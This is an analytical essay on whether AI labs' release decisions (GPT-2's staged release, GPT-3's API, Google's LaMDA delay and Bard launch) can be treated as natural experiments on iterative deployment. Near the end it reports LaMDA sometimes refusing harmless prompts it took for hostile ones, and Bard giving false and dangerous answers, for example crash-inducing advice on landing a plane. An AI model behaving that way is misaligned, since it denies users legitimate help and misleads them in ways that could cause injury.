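# Developers' release strategies as natural experiments on iterative deployment

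## What does iterative deployment claim, and what is missing from the evidence?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and applying lessons from real use of each one to the next. OpenAI treats it as both a safety principle and a way of doing business. It argues that the public will use a system in ways its developer didn't think of, so a developer who releases early finds failures while they are still small enough to fix. The rival view is that a developer should hold a system back until longer testing, or use by a few selected outsiders, has shown what it can do.

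Whether it is safer to release a model or keep it in the laboratory is a factual question, but a hard one to answer. When OpenAI releases a model, nobody can observe what would have happened had it kept that model in the laboratory. Other developers made different choices with similar systems at about the same time, so the closest available comparison is between release strategies (a developer's decisions about when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a finished model available). Whether that comparison is close enough depends first on what OpenAI claims, and its wording has changed over seven years.

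### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write text itself. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but believed that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion.

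Three months later, in an update to the same post, OpenAI changed its plan to what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually and taking time after each stage to study the effects. It released a version with 345 million parameters, up from 117 million in February, and shared the two larger versions only with partners in AI and security research. In August it published the next larger version and wrote that the partners' research and the observed use of that version would factor into its later release decisions. It released the full model in November.

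OpenAI listed its findings when it published that last version. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the average scores were 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on texts of their own choosing) to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

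The informative findings came from research partners and OpenAI's own staff. The main result of watching the public use the smaller versions was an absence of bad news. Meanwhile, withholding the larger versions had become somewhat less effective. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. OpenAI also noted that larger language models had come out since August. It finished the sequence of releases anyway, to give later developers a complete test case.

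### From a test case to a doctrine

OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, differently. From June 2020, it let developers and researchers use the model through an API, an interface for sending text to the model and receiving its output while the model stays on the company's machines. OpenAI could therefore monitor use and cut off people who broke its rules. It reported what it learned in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at the company.

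OpenAI had prepared mostly for political disinformation. Because earlier campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, it capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on rule violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI also found that academic test sets often failed to reflect the problems it met in practice, and began to build its own.

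OpenAI concluded from this experience that deployment had enriched its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". In a footnote, however, it acknowledged that some models will benefit more than others from study before release, and that it can be valuable for different developers to take different paths.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI extended the argument from current products to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that deploying weaker systems first keeps a developer from having only one chance to get a very powerful one right. It also argued that planning without experience is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology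 and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, but it named no threshold for doing so.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives a rationale for iterative deployment. In what it calls a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly changes everything, and developers can only prepare by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and the current system is the best guide to the next. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might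 test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed, instead of releasing the model generally.

OpenAI's chief executive restated the doctrine in *Our principles* in April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability, that this takes time, and that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added a call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

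### The dispute over what happened in 2019

The 2025 text used GPT-2 as an example of the discontinuous view of AGI, with caution out of proportion to the system's apparent power. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported an objection from Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI. Brundage said the handling of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said that no part of the decision rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

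OpenAI's 2019 posts mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. In them, the company gives misuse of a text generator as its reason and says nothing about a sudden leap to AGI. His account of the sequence of events is a little too neat. OpenAI did not announce a series of larger releases in February. It announced that plan in May, and MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI's later account also has some basis, because the company did treat GPT-2 partly as practice. It hoped in February that the experiment would inform debate about publication, and in November that it would help developers of future powerful models. But a company can practice for harder cases without believing that they will arrive overnight. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Brundage was the first-named author of the May update and OpenAI in 2025 was defending its current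 policy.

Brundage worried that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, the burden of proof will fall on anyone who urges delay. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would keep releasing models until they had it. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems.

The dispute also affects how the evidence is counted. GPT-2 looks like a precaution that delayed a harmless model for nine months if it is classified as withholding, but like a success for going slowly, in which the developer checked its fears before each step, if it is classified as gradual release. Altman's 2026 account includes both readings, since he called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect and credited that worry with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

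The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that hindsight misleads here because nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do in public hands. On this view, developers release in steps to test whether a fear is justified while they can still switch the system off. The post is right about the uncertainty, but it overstates OpenAI's ability to switch the system off. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, so at each stage OpenAI could only decline to publish the next size. The API it adopted for GPT-3 gave it much more of the control that thezvi has in mind.

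### Three predictions

Apart from its history, the doctrine implies at least three things that events could contradict.

The surfacing prediction is that release reveals failures the developer's own testing missed, and does so sooner than holding the model back would. GPT-3's medical spam fits the first half of that prediction. Evidence that testers had found most of the later problems before launch would count against it, as would a developer that kept a comparable model in house and found the same failures just as early. OpenAI raised a complication, which is that it had anticipated some misuse of GPT-3 but not how prevalent that misuse would be. Testers can discover in a laboratory that a model will write spam, but it is much harder for them to learn how many people will want it, so a fair test of the prediction should also credit release for showing how common a misuse is.

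The correction prediction is that release reveals failures and developers fix them before more dangerous systems arrive. Testing it requires knowing when each failure was discovered, when a fix worked, and when the next, more capable system was released. The prediction fails if the same fault recurs across generations, or if fixes regularly arrive after the successor does. OpenAI can cite an example that supports the prediction. It had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data only lightly, because it regarded the model as an internal research artefact, and it put more work into removing such material for later models.

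It is less clear how well the lessons from such examples apply to later models. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones. According to thezvi, the method is good only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. This suggests checking whether failures ever lead a developer to delay its next model. A company that logs many failures but never delays a successor because of them may still be correcting its products, but its record would be weak evidence that correction keeps pace with danger.

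The adaptation prediction, that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adjust, is the hardest to make precise because it is unclear what adjustment would look like. Evidence against it might be schools or security teams that are no better prepared for the fifth system than they were for the first. Signs that releases shorten the time available to adjust would be stronger evidence against it. In 2023, OpenAI named accelerating an unsafe race as a possible downside, and thezvi describes ChatGPT as a starting gun for use of and spending on AI. If a release brings the next, stronger system forward by a year, the public gains practice with the current system but has a year less to prepare for the next one. Comparisons between developers are also least useful for this prediction. When one company holds back, the public is still exposed to other companies' releases, so there is no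 unexposed group to use for comparison.

### The claim that needs a comparison

Arguments about iterative deployment often conflate two claims, one much stronger than the other. The absolute claim is that a developer learns something about safety by releasing a model. One good example is enough to establish this, and GPT-3 provides several. Each example requires evidence that the developer did not already know what it learned from the release, but does not require a control group.

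The second, comparative claim is that a developer learns more, and with smaller downsides, by releasing than by testing longer in house or by restricted release (access for selected outside users only). A policy of early release depends on this claim because a developer also learns something from each alternative.

OpenAI's 2022 text shows how wide the gap is. The company knew what it had learned from nearly two years of outside use, but not what the same staff would have found in that time if they had kept the model internal and paid, say, a few hundred testers to try to make money dishonestly with it. The phrase about research alone is an estimate of what they would have found, made by people who were well placed to judge but had nothing to check it against. In the same post, OpenAI finds that its approach reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. That may well be true, but it leaves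 open whether a more cautious approach would have reduced harm further.

Much of the experience behind the 2022 text also came from something close to restricted release. GPT-3 began as a private beta with a small user base. OpenAI reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited how much they could use, and it had only recently ended the waitlist when it wrote up its lessons. The lessons are therefore evidence for some outside use over none, but much weaker evidence that a developer learns a great deal more from general availability than from a small group of vetted users. Internal deployment is another alternative, in which a developer's own staff use a model for practical work before or without outside release. OpenAI published a report on internal deployment in July 2026.

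The comparison also has to include the downsides of each option. The spam that taught OpenAI something about GPT-3 was itself a harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has raised concerns about AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. Delay has a downside too, since people go without a useful product in the meantime. A list of lessons learned leaves out these downsides and covers only the option that the developer took.

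In 2025, OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected sudden progress saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn. OpenAI was explaining why people disagree, but its account also suggests that the release by itself could not settle the disagreement.

### What a control group would supply

Suppose a man with a cough takes syrup on Monday and is well by Friday. The syrup may have cured him, or the cough may have passed anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened to him that week without the syrup, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore use a control group as a substitute, made up of people as similar to him as possible who do not take the syrup.

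It is hard to find groups that are "as similar as possible" when people choose for themselves whether to take the syrup. Those who buy it may have worse coughs, or they may be careful people who also go to bed early. A factor that influences both who takes the treatment and how they fare afterwards is called a confound, and its influence can be mistaken for an effect of the syrup. Researchers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether each patient gets the syrup. When they can't, a chance event occasionally decides instead. For example, if a delivery van breaks down and one of the town's two pharmacies has no syrup for a week, whether a person goes without depends on which pharmacy is nearer. This is a natural experiment, a comparison in which events outside the researcher's control, ideally unrelated to the outcome, decided who got the treatment.

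Measuring the effect of iterative deployment would require comparing what happens when a developer releases a finished model with what happens when the same developer holds the same model back. Only one of these outcomes can be observed, so any study needs a substitute for the other, and three cases from the early 2020s are the obvious candidates. Google presented LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in 2021 and kept it out of general use until 2023. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had a working version of its assistant Claude in 2022 but did not release it until the following year. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, in a form that Altman has since called a "bumbling preview", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

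Each company in these cases made its own release decision, partly based on its own view of the danger. A company that worries more about danger may also test more thoroughly and build differently. Comparing the companies can still be useful under certain formal conditions, but the comparison starts out closer to one between people who chose their own medicine than to a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who gets it.

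## What makes a difference between companies a usable experiment?

Statisticians describe the missing comparison by giving each company two results, one for each release decision it could have made. Suppose the result of interest is the number of severe failures in the first year after a model's launch. Y_i(early) is the number company i would have if it launched the model as soon as training ended, and Y_i(late) is the number it would have if it first tested the same model in house for a year. These two numbers are the company's potential outcomes. The effect of early release on company i is the difference between them:

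Y_i(early) − Y_i(late)

If the difference is negative, early release prevented failures at that company.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, traced the use of potential outcomes in studying causes to a 1974 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland called the obstacle in the cough syrup example, that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." He also stressed that a cause only has an effect relative to some other cause. Early release might prevent one failure compared with a year of in-house testing but add three compared with restricted release, so people who compare a launch with different alternatives can disagree about whether it helped, even if they agree on every fact about it.

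People get around the problem every day by assuming that things stay the same. Someone who turns on a light assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second earlier. Laboratory scientists prepare two samples carefully and assume that one can stand in for the other. Holland pointed out that careful preparation makes such assumptions plausible but can't prove them. Both assumptions are much less plausible for AI developers, since a company can't go back to how it was before a launch, and nobody prepared two rival companies to be identical.

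Holland's statistical alternative was to estimate the average effect over a large population instead of the effect on any single unit. The researcher uses some units to learn about one treatment and the rest to learn about the other. The estimate can be badly wrong when the two groups differ to begin with.

### Why a gap between companies is not an effect

Here is an invented example with two companies. The numbers are severe failures in the first year after launch.

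| | Early release | Late release | Effect of early release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small company | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Large company | 9 | 12 | −3 |

Early release helps both companies, but it prevents no more than three failures at either. The small company releases early and has five failures, while the large one releases late and has 12. An observer who sees only these two outcomes might conclude that early release prevents seven failures.

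The rest of the gap becomes visible if we add and subtract the small company's missing result:

Y_small(early) − Y_large(late) = [Y_small(early) − Y_small(late)] + [Y_small(late) − Y_large(late)]

−7 = (5 − 6) + (6 − 12) = −1 − 6

The −1 is the effect on the company that released early. The −6 is the baseline difference, the gap between the companies if both had released late. Holland derived the same kind of split for group averages, assuming for simplicity that the treatment affects every unit equally. The equation always holds, but the observer can't use it to recover the −1 without the 6, which nobody saw. The observer needs some other reason to think the baseline difference is small, or some other way to estimate it.

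If the two companies had made the opposite decisions, the observer would have seen a difference of 9 − 6 = +3 and concluded that early release causes failures.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which company releases early. The gap is −7 for heads and +3 for tails, which averages out at −2, the average of the true effects of −1 and −3. Random assignment works because these errors cancel out on average, but it needs many units for the result to be close to that average. A single toss between two companies gives an estimate that is wrong by five in one direction or the other.

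Real companies don't choose release dates by coin toss, and the large company may have waited because it expected twelve failures. If companies that expect more failures usually wait longer, comparisons will tend to make early release look better than it is. Comparisons could also make early release look worse than it is, for instance if the companies that wait are more careful in general and would have had fewer failures whenever they launched.

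### When an outside event decides

*Capitalizing on Natural Experiments to Improve Our Understanding of Population Health* (Bor, 2016) calls John Snow's 1853 study of cholera in London the most famous natural experiment in public health. Snow compared customers of companies that supplied drinking water from upstream of the city's sewage outflows with customers of companies that supplied it from downstream. The comparison is informative as long as neither group was already more likely to catch cholera for some other reason.

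Political scientists often describe assignment in a natural experiment as "as if" random. Thad Dunning uses this standard, under which the researcher must give a credible argument because nobody ran a lottery. His book-length guide to natural experiments (Dunning, 2012) emphasises strong research design over complex statistical analysis. This is sound advice for comparing developers, because there are too few companies for statistical adjustment to help much.

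Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, objects that "as if random" confuses chance with comparability. She imagines someone who stacks paper applications on a desk, blows a fan at them and accepts the ones that fall to the floor. Nobody can predict exactly which ones will fall. But if the pile is in alphabetical order and the fan mostly catches the top sheets, the accepted group will have too many names from the start of the alphabet. Since surnames are often associated with ethnicity, the groups will probably differ in many other ways.

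Titiunik's own definition of a natural experiment has three conditions. The researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment of treatments, and doesn't know the probability of each possible assignment. The third condition is that an event outside the units' direct control gives each of them some chance of either treatment. For example, a family can build its house from stronger materials but can't control the severity of an earthquake, so chance plays some part in which houses fall down. A company that sets its own launch date doesn't meet the third condition because it directly controls its treatment, so comparing it with a rival is an ordinary observational study under Titiunik's definition. Some researchers call any comparison with a control group a natural experiment, but using the term more loosely doesn't make the evidence stronger.

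Two of her examples show how much the method of assignment matters. In Texas, state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide whether they would serve two or four years before the next election. This was a real lottery, although the researcher didn't run it, so the usual tools for analysing experiments apply. In Copenhagen, officials, rather than a lottery or the districts themselves, chose four of the city's fifteen districts to try out local administration for four years from 1996. The researcher Lassen then compared turnout across districts in a referendum on the scheme. The officials had explained that they wanted a group that was representative in population and social conditions, so Lassen knew which differences to adjust for. He also knew when the decision was made, so he could check how similar the districts had been beforehand.

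For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be something like a flood at a data centre that delayed one company's launch but not its rival's. A delay by a regulator might also count, but only if the regulator wasn't responding to the model's danger. Titiunik makes a similar point about Copenhagen, where officials from high-crime districts might have lobbied harder for local control. Researchers could not then have treated those districts as comparable to the others, even though the city made the final decision.

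Each company must also have had a real chance of choosing either release strategy. If one company's founders would never have released early, we can learn little from its record about what early release would have done there, and Titiunik advises researchers to leave such units out. Researchers can check whether districts were similar before the decision by comparing their averages, but two companies will always differ, and no statistical test can settle whether the differences matter.

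That leaves historical evidence about who decided what and why. Kocher and Monteiro argue in *Lines of Demarcation* that every natural experiment depends on such evidence, so there are no grounds for considering natural experiments superior to historical research. That goes a little too far, because a natural event such as a flood is easier to verify than a motive. But it fits AI companies, where much of the evidence about a release decision comes from people with a stake in how the decision looks.

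### When one launch changes another company's results

So far the example has assumed that each company's failures depend only on its own decision. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, observe that researchers usually make this assumption and that it is obviously false in many settings. They give the example of infectious disease, where vaccinating one person can protect another. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes how advertisements for designer clothes can raise purchases among teenagers who never saw them. Statisticians call these effects on others interference, or spillover.

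AI companies can read each other's publications, hire each other's staff and watch each other's products fail. Suppose the large company studies the small one's launch, learns how users break such models, and fixes several faults before its own launch. Its figure falls from 12 to 7. The observed gap is now 5 − 7 = −2, so early release looks much less useful than it did when the gap was −7. But it has done no less good than before. The small company still has one failure fewer than it would have had, and the large company now has five fewer. The early launch prevented six failures across the two companies, and the comparison shows a gap of only two. (The −2 also happens to equal the average effect in the original example, but this is a coincidence.)

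Spillovers can also make early release look better than it is. If the small company's launch alarmed the large one into rushing its final tests, the large company's figure might rise from 12 to 15. The gap would widen to −10, and the harm done by the early launch would count in its favour.

Interference also makes it harder to define the effect of a company's decision. Two companies with two options each can make four combinations of decisions, so each company has four potential outcomes instead of two. With ten companies, each has 1,024. When a population divides into groups that don't influence each other, such as distant villages, researchers can still compare whole groups. But the leading AI developers all belong to one group, and there is no separate AI industry to compare it with.

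### How little two cases can prove

Even without spillovers, the comparison would rest on very few companies. The usual justification for drawing conclusions from so few cases is John Stuart Mill's 1843 method of difference. Mill held that if two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, and the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. Holland considers this almost an exact statement of a causal effect, but he treats the two cases as the same unit, while people who compare countries or companies have to use different units.

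In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Lieberson examined studies that apply Mill's methods to a handful of cases. He found that the researchers must assume that causes work deterministically, that measurements contain no errors, that only one cause is at work, and that causes don't interact. He argued that these assumptions are normally inappropriate because they contradict any realistic view of most social processes.

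The invented companies show how damaging each of these can be. Failures depend partly on luck, so the 5 and the 6 are better understood as long-run averages. If failures arrive independently at those average rates, the small company would still record more of them after an early release than after a late one about a third of the time, by chance. Measurement error can also mislead, because overlooking a single failure would erase or double an effect of −1. Company size also affects the number of failures, and it produced most of the original gap. Size interacts with release too, because early release prevents one failure at the small company and three at the large one, so even the exact effect at the small company would be a poor estimate of the effect at the large one.

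In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon makes the related criticism that Mill's methods consider only deterministic relationships. He recommends comparing conditional probabilities, in this case the probability of a serious failure given early release and given late release. The outcome of one company's early release, whether a disaster or a smooth launch, doesn't settle whether early release usually helps.

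Researchers who study a few cases can reply that they not only compare outcomes but also trace the sequence of events within each case. This is a good reply for the absolute claim, since a company's records may show that staff didn't know about a fault until users reported it. But the comparative claim depends on when staff would have found the fault without users, which the records can't show.

### What to measure

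The example also depended on being able to count severe failures, and on the count being the right thing to compare. Raw counts are a poor measure, most obviously because they grow with use. Suppose one product has 50 severe failures in 100 million conversations and another has 10 in 5 million. The first has five times as many failures but only a quarter of the failure rate. A model that stays in the laboratory has no public incidents, no matter how it would behave if released. Failures per unit of use are therefore a better basis for comparison, although the total still matters to the people harmed.

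Counts of misuse also depend on how closely anyone looks for it. OpenAI caught far more misuse of GPT-3 than of GPT-2, but it could watch people use GPT-3 through the API, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from more misuse and how much from better monitoring.

A high count of reported faults can support the case for early release, since the surfacing prediction implies there will be many, but critics can read the same count as a record of harm. Researchers should therefore record the number of faults found separately from the damage each one did before the company fixed it. They should set the severity scale before looking at the cases, or they may be tempted to be harsher on companies they already distrust.

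Time to discovery tests the surfacing prediction more directly, but it has to be measured from the end of training. Suppose two companies finish training similar models in January. One launches in February, and users find a dangerous fault in April. The other launches the following January, and users find the same fault a month later. Measured from launch, discovery took two months at the early company and one at the late company, but measured from the end of training, it took three and thirteen. Averages leave out faults that nobody has found yet, which tends to make them misleadingly short for recent models, so it is fairer to compare models at the same age.

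Testing the prediction about correction requires two further measures, how long a company takes to fix a fault and whether the fault recurs in its next model. The time to fix should run until a retest shows that the fault is gone. A company might patch every fault within a day and still see many of them recur in its next model, which would suggest that it is repairing products without learning much about how to build the next one.

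All of these measures have a weakness when companies launch at different times. The first year after a late launch falls later on the calendar than the first year after an early one, with different users and possibly more skilled attackers.

### A checklist for each case

1. What did each company actually do with its model, and what is the alternative? "Late" could mean more in-house testing, restricted release or no release at all.
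2. Who or what decided? An outside event is better evidence than a company's own choice, unless the event was a response to how dangerous the model seemed.
3. Could each company realistically have made the other decision?
4. How did the companies and their models differ beforehand, and would those differences make early release look better or worse?
5. Did the earlier launch teach the later company something, or hurry it?
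6. Do the figures allow for the amount of use, the time since training ended and how hard people were looking?
7. How surprising would the same record be if the timing of release had made no difference?

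## What did Google's delay of LaMDA show?

Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept both that chatbot and its more capable successor, LaMDA, out of general use. By the time Google launched a public chatbot in March 2023, some of its own staff had warned against doing so, and the product had already made an expensive mistake in an advertisement. The bad launch could support iterative deployment, because Google had held back for years, but it could equally be a harm caused by OpenAI's early release, because Google launched in response to ChatGPT.

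### From Meena to Bard

Google presented the first of these chatbots, Meena, on 28 January 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported that crowdworkers judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, and people averaged 86%. Mitsuku, a prize-winning rival, scored 56%, according to MIT Technology Review. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a demo to outsiders because of safety and bias challenges, though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

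Meena's developers proposed a limited release like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google's voice assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The team behind the assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, ran experiments with the chatbot, but executives did not approve a public demo.

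Meanwhile the researchers gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year and founded Character.AI.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. He said Google decided against it when his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy inside the company. If he is right, that controversy is the closest this case comes to the outside event a natural experiment needs, because an engineer's belief that a chatbot is sentient has little to do with how often it gives false or harmful answers. But the account rests on Lemoine's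 word, and Google's executives still chose how to react.

At the same conference Google announced a much narrower product, an app called AI Test Kitchen. Quartz reported that thousands of employees had tested it, and Google planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers next. On 25 August Google began an unusually tight restricted release, letting small groups of users in the United States try three demos of LaMDA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). In one demo a user named a place and explored it in conversation, in another LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in the third it talked only about dogs.

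About a week after ChatGPT launched on 30 November, Google employees asked executives at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the company had to get this right, according to CNBC's report on the meeting (reposted by Newsio, 2022). Dean thought the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout and joked that such models, when unsure, might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal.

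Two months later, on 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Google's own public chatbot, Bard. ChatGPT had reportedly set off what Fortune (2023) called a "code red" at the company, and Quartz later reported that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. The announcement came the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Bard ran on what AIwire (2023) called a lightweight version of LaMDA. Google opened Bard to the public in March, 22 months after Pichai first showed LaMDA on stage.

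### Why Google waited

Safety is the best-documented reason for the delay. Google gave it in writing in January 2020, when it had no need to excuse falling behind a rival. The reasons for the later refusals are less certain, because former employees and other insiders described them to the Journal in 2023, when caution already seemed to have hurt Google. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said leaders had rejected a limited release because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

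Dean gave two more reasons at the December 2022 meeting. One was accuracy, which he considered especially important for anything resembling search. The other was reputation. He said Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively. Pichai and Dean argued that an error would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers.

The evidence that Google was protecting its search business is weaker. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried about how public demos would affect search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. That worry is plausible, but neither Pichai nor Dean gave it as a reason in the remarks that CNBC reported. Employees who spoke to Bloomberg stressed ethics instead, saying the company had been wary of the technology's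 power and of what it would mean to build it into search (*Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say*, The Star, 2023).

Pichai gave his own account on a podcast in April 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said Google had withheld LaMDA over quality and safety, and that the model had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they would rate highly. He presented the delay as a strategy. His account agrees with the 2020 statement on safety and with Dean on quality, but he gave the detail about human feedback more than three years after the event, and he is the executive with the most to gain from making the delay look deliberate. Reputation, which Dean had stressed to staff, plays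 little part in Pichai's account.

Google's reasons for waiting affect how much the comparison with OpenAI can prove. Google waited partly because it knew the model had serious faults, which biases the comparison in favour of early release. It also waited because errors would do more damage to a company of its size and standing, a reason unrelated to whether LaMDA was more dangerous than ChatGPT.

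### What Google learned without a public release

Google researchers published a detailed account of LaMDA in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described versions with up to 137 billion parameters and measured each one's safety and what they called groundedness.

The researchers measured safety by giving the model 1,458 provocative messages that crowdworkers had written to make it misbehave. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation. The researchers also used 784 conversational turns to measure groundedness, the share of replies making claims about the world that authoritative sources could support.

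| Version of the model | Safety (%) | Groundedness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 137 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| 137 billion, also trained to look up facts | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Making the model almost 70 times larger improved its safety score by about three points. Fine-tuning improved it by nearly seven more, using a tiny number of human ratings compared with the original training data. Unsafe replies to the provocative messages fell from about 175 (12%) to about 70 (4.8%). Google learned this useful lesson about making chatbots safer from paid testers.

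The groundedness results were more worrying. Even the best version, which could consult a search system, gave inadequate support in more than a quarter of the replies that made claims. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest as a teaching exercise, about 30% of its replies contained facts that they couldn't trace to a known source. An unsupported claim isn't always false, but a company that reads these figures should expect its chatbot to invent things. Smaller versions with the same training did worse, with groundedness of 64.6% at 8 billion parameters and 53% at 2 billion, which is a bad sign for a product built on a lightweight model.

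Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most participants in their adversarial tests found common problems but not rare ones, and that the rare ones could have severe consequences. The testers were also disproportionately aged between 25 and 34, and the safety objectives were written for American society. The researchers wanted to continue testing at scale with a more diverse group. This is close to the argument for release, although they proposed to work with trusted partners. In a separate announcement, *LaMDA* (2022), Google called its safety metric very early work.

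Google's executives came to a similar view before ChatGPT existed. Pichai told the May 2022 conference that, to make progress, Google needed people to try the technology and give feedback, as BigDATAwire reported. When the company extended AI Test Kitchen to New Zealand that October, Google (2022) wrote that outside feedback was now the most helpful next step. By then it had tested LaMDA internally for a year and had hired experts to attack it. They found that LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background, and that it sometimes failed to answer because it couldn't tell a harmless prompt from a hostile one.

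So Google accepted a mild form of the surfacing prediction, and its own evidence supports part of it. Testers had found the main faults but expected to have missed rare ones. AI Test Kitchen was poorly suited to finding the rare ones, because limiting users to talking about dogs couldn't show how they would use an open-ended chatbot. Google therefore entered 2023 with very little experience of how the public would use its model, despite having plenty of test results.

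### What went wrong after the announcement

Bard made its first public mistake in a promotional video, before Google had released it to the public. It credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken almost two decades earlier. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The fall is a poor measure of harm, since a wrong fact about a telescope hurts nobody. Investors were probably reacting to the mistake as a sign that Google would lose ground to Microsoft.

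Employees whom Google asked to test Bard shortly before launch complained of more serious errors. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes one who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on how to land a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

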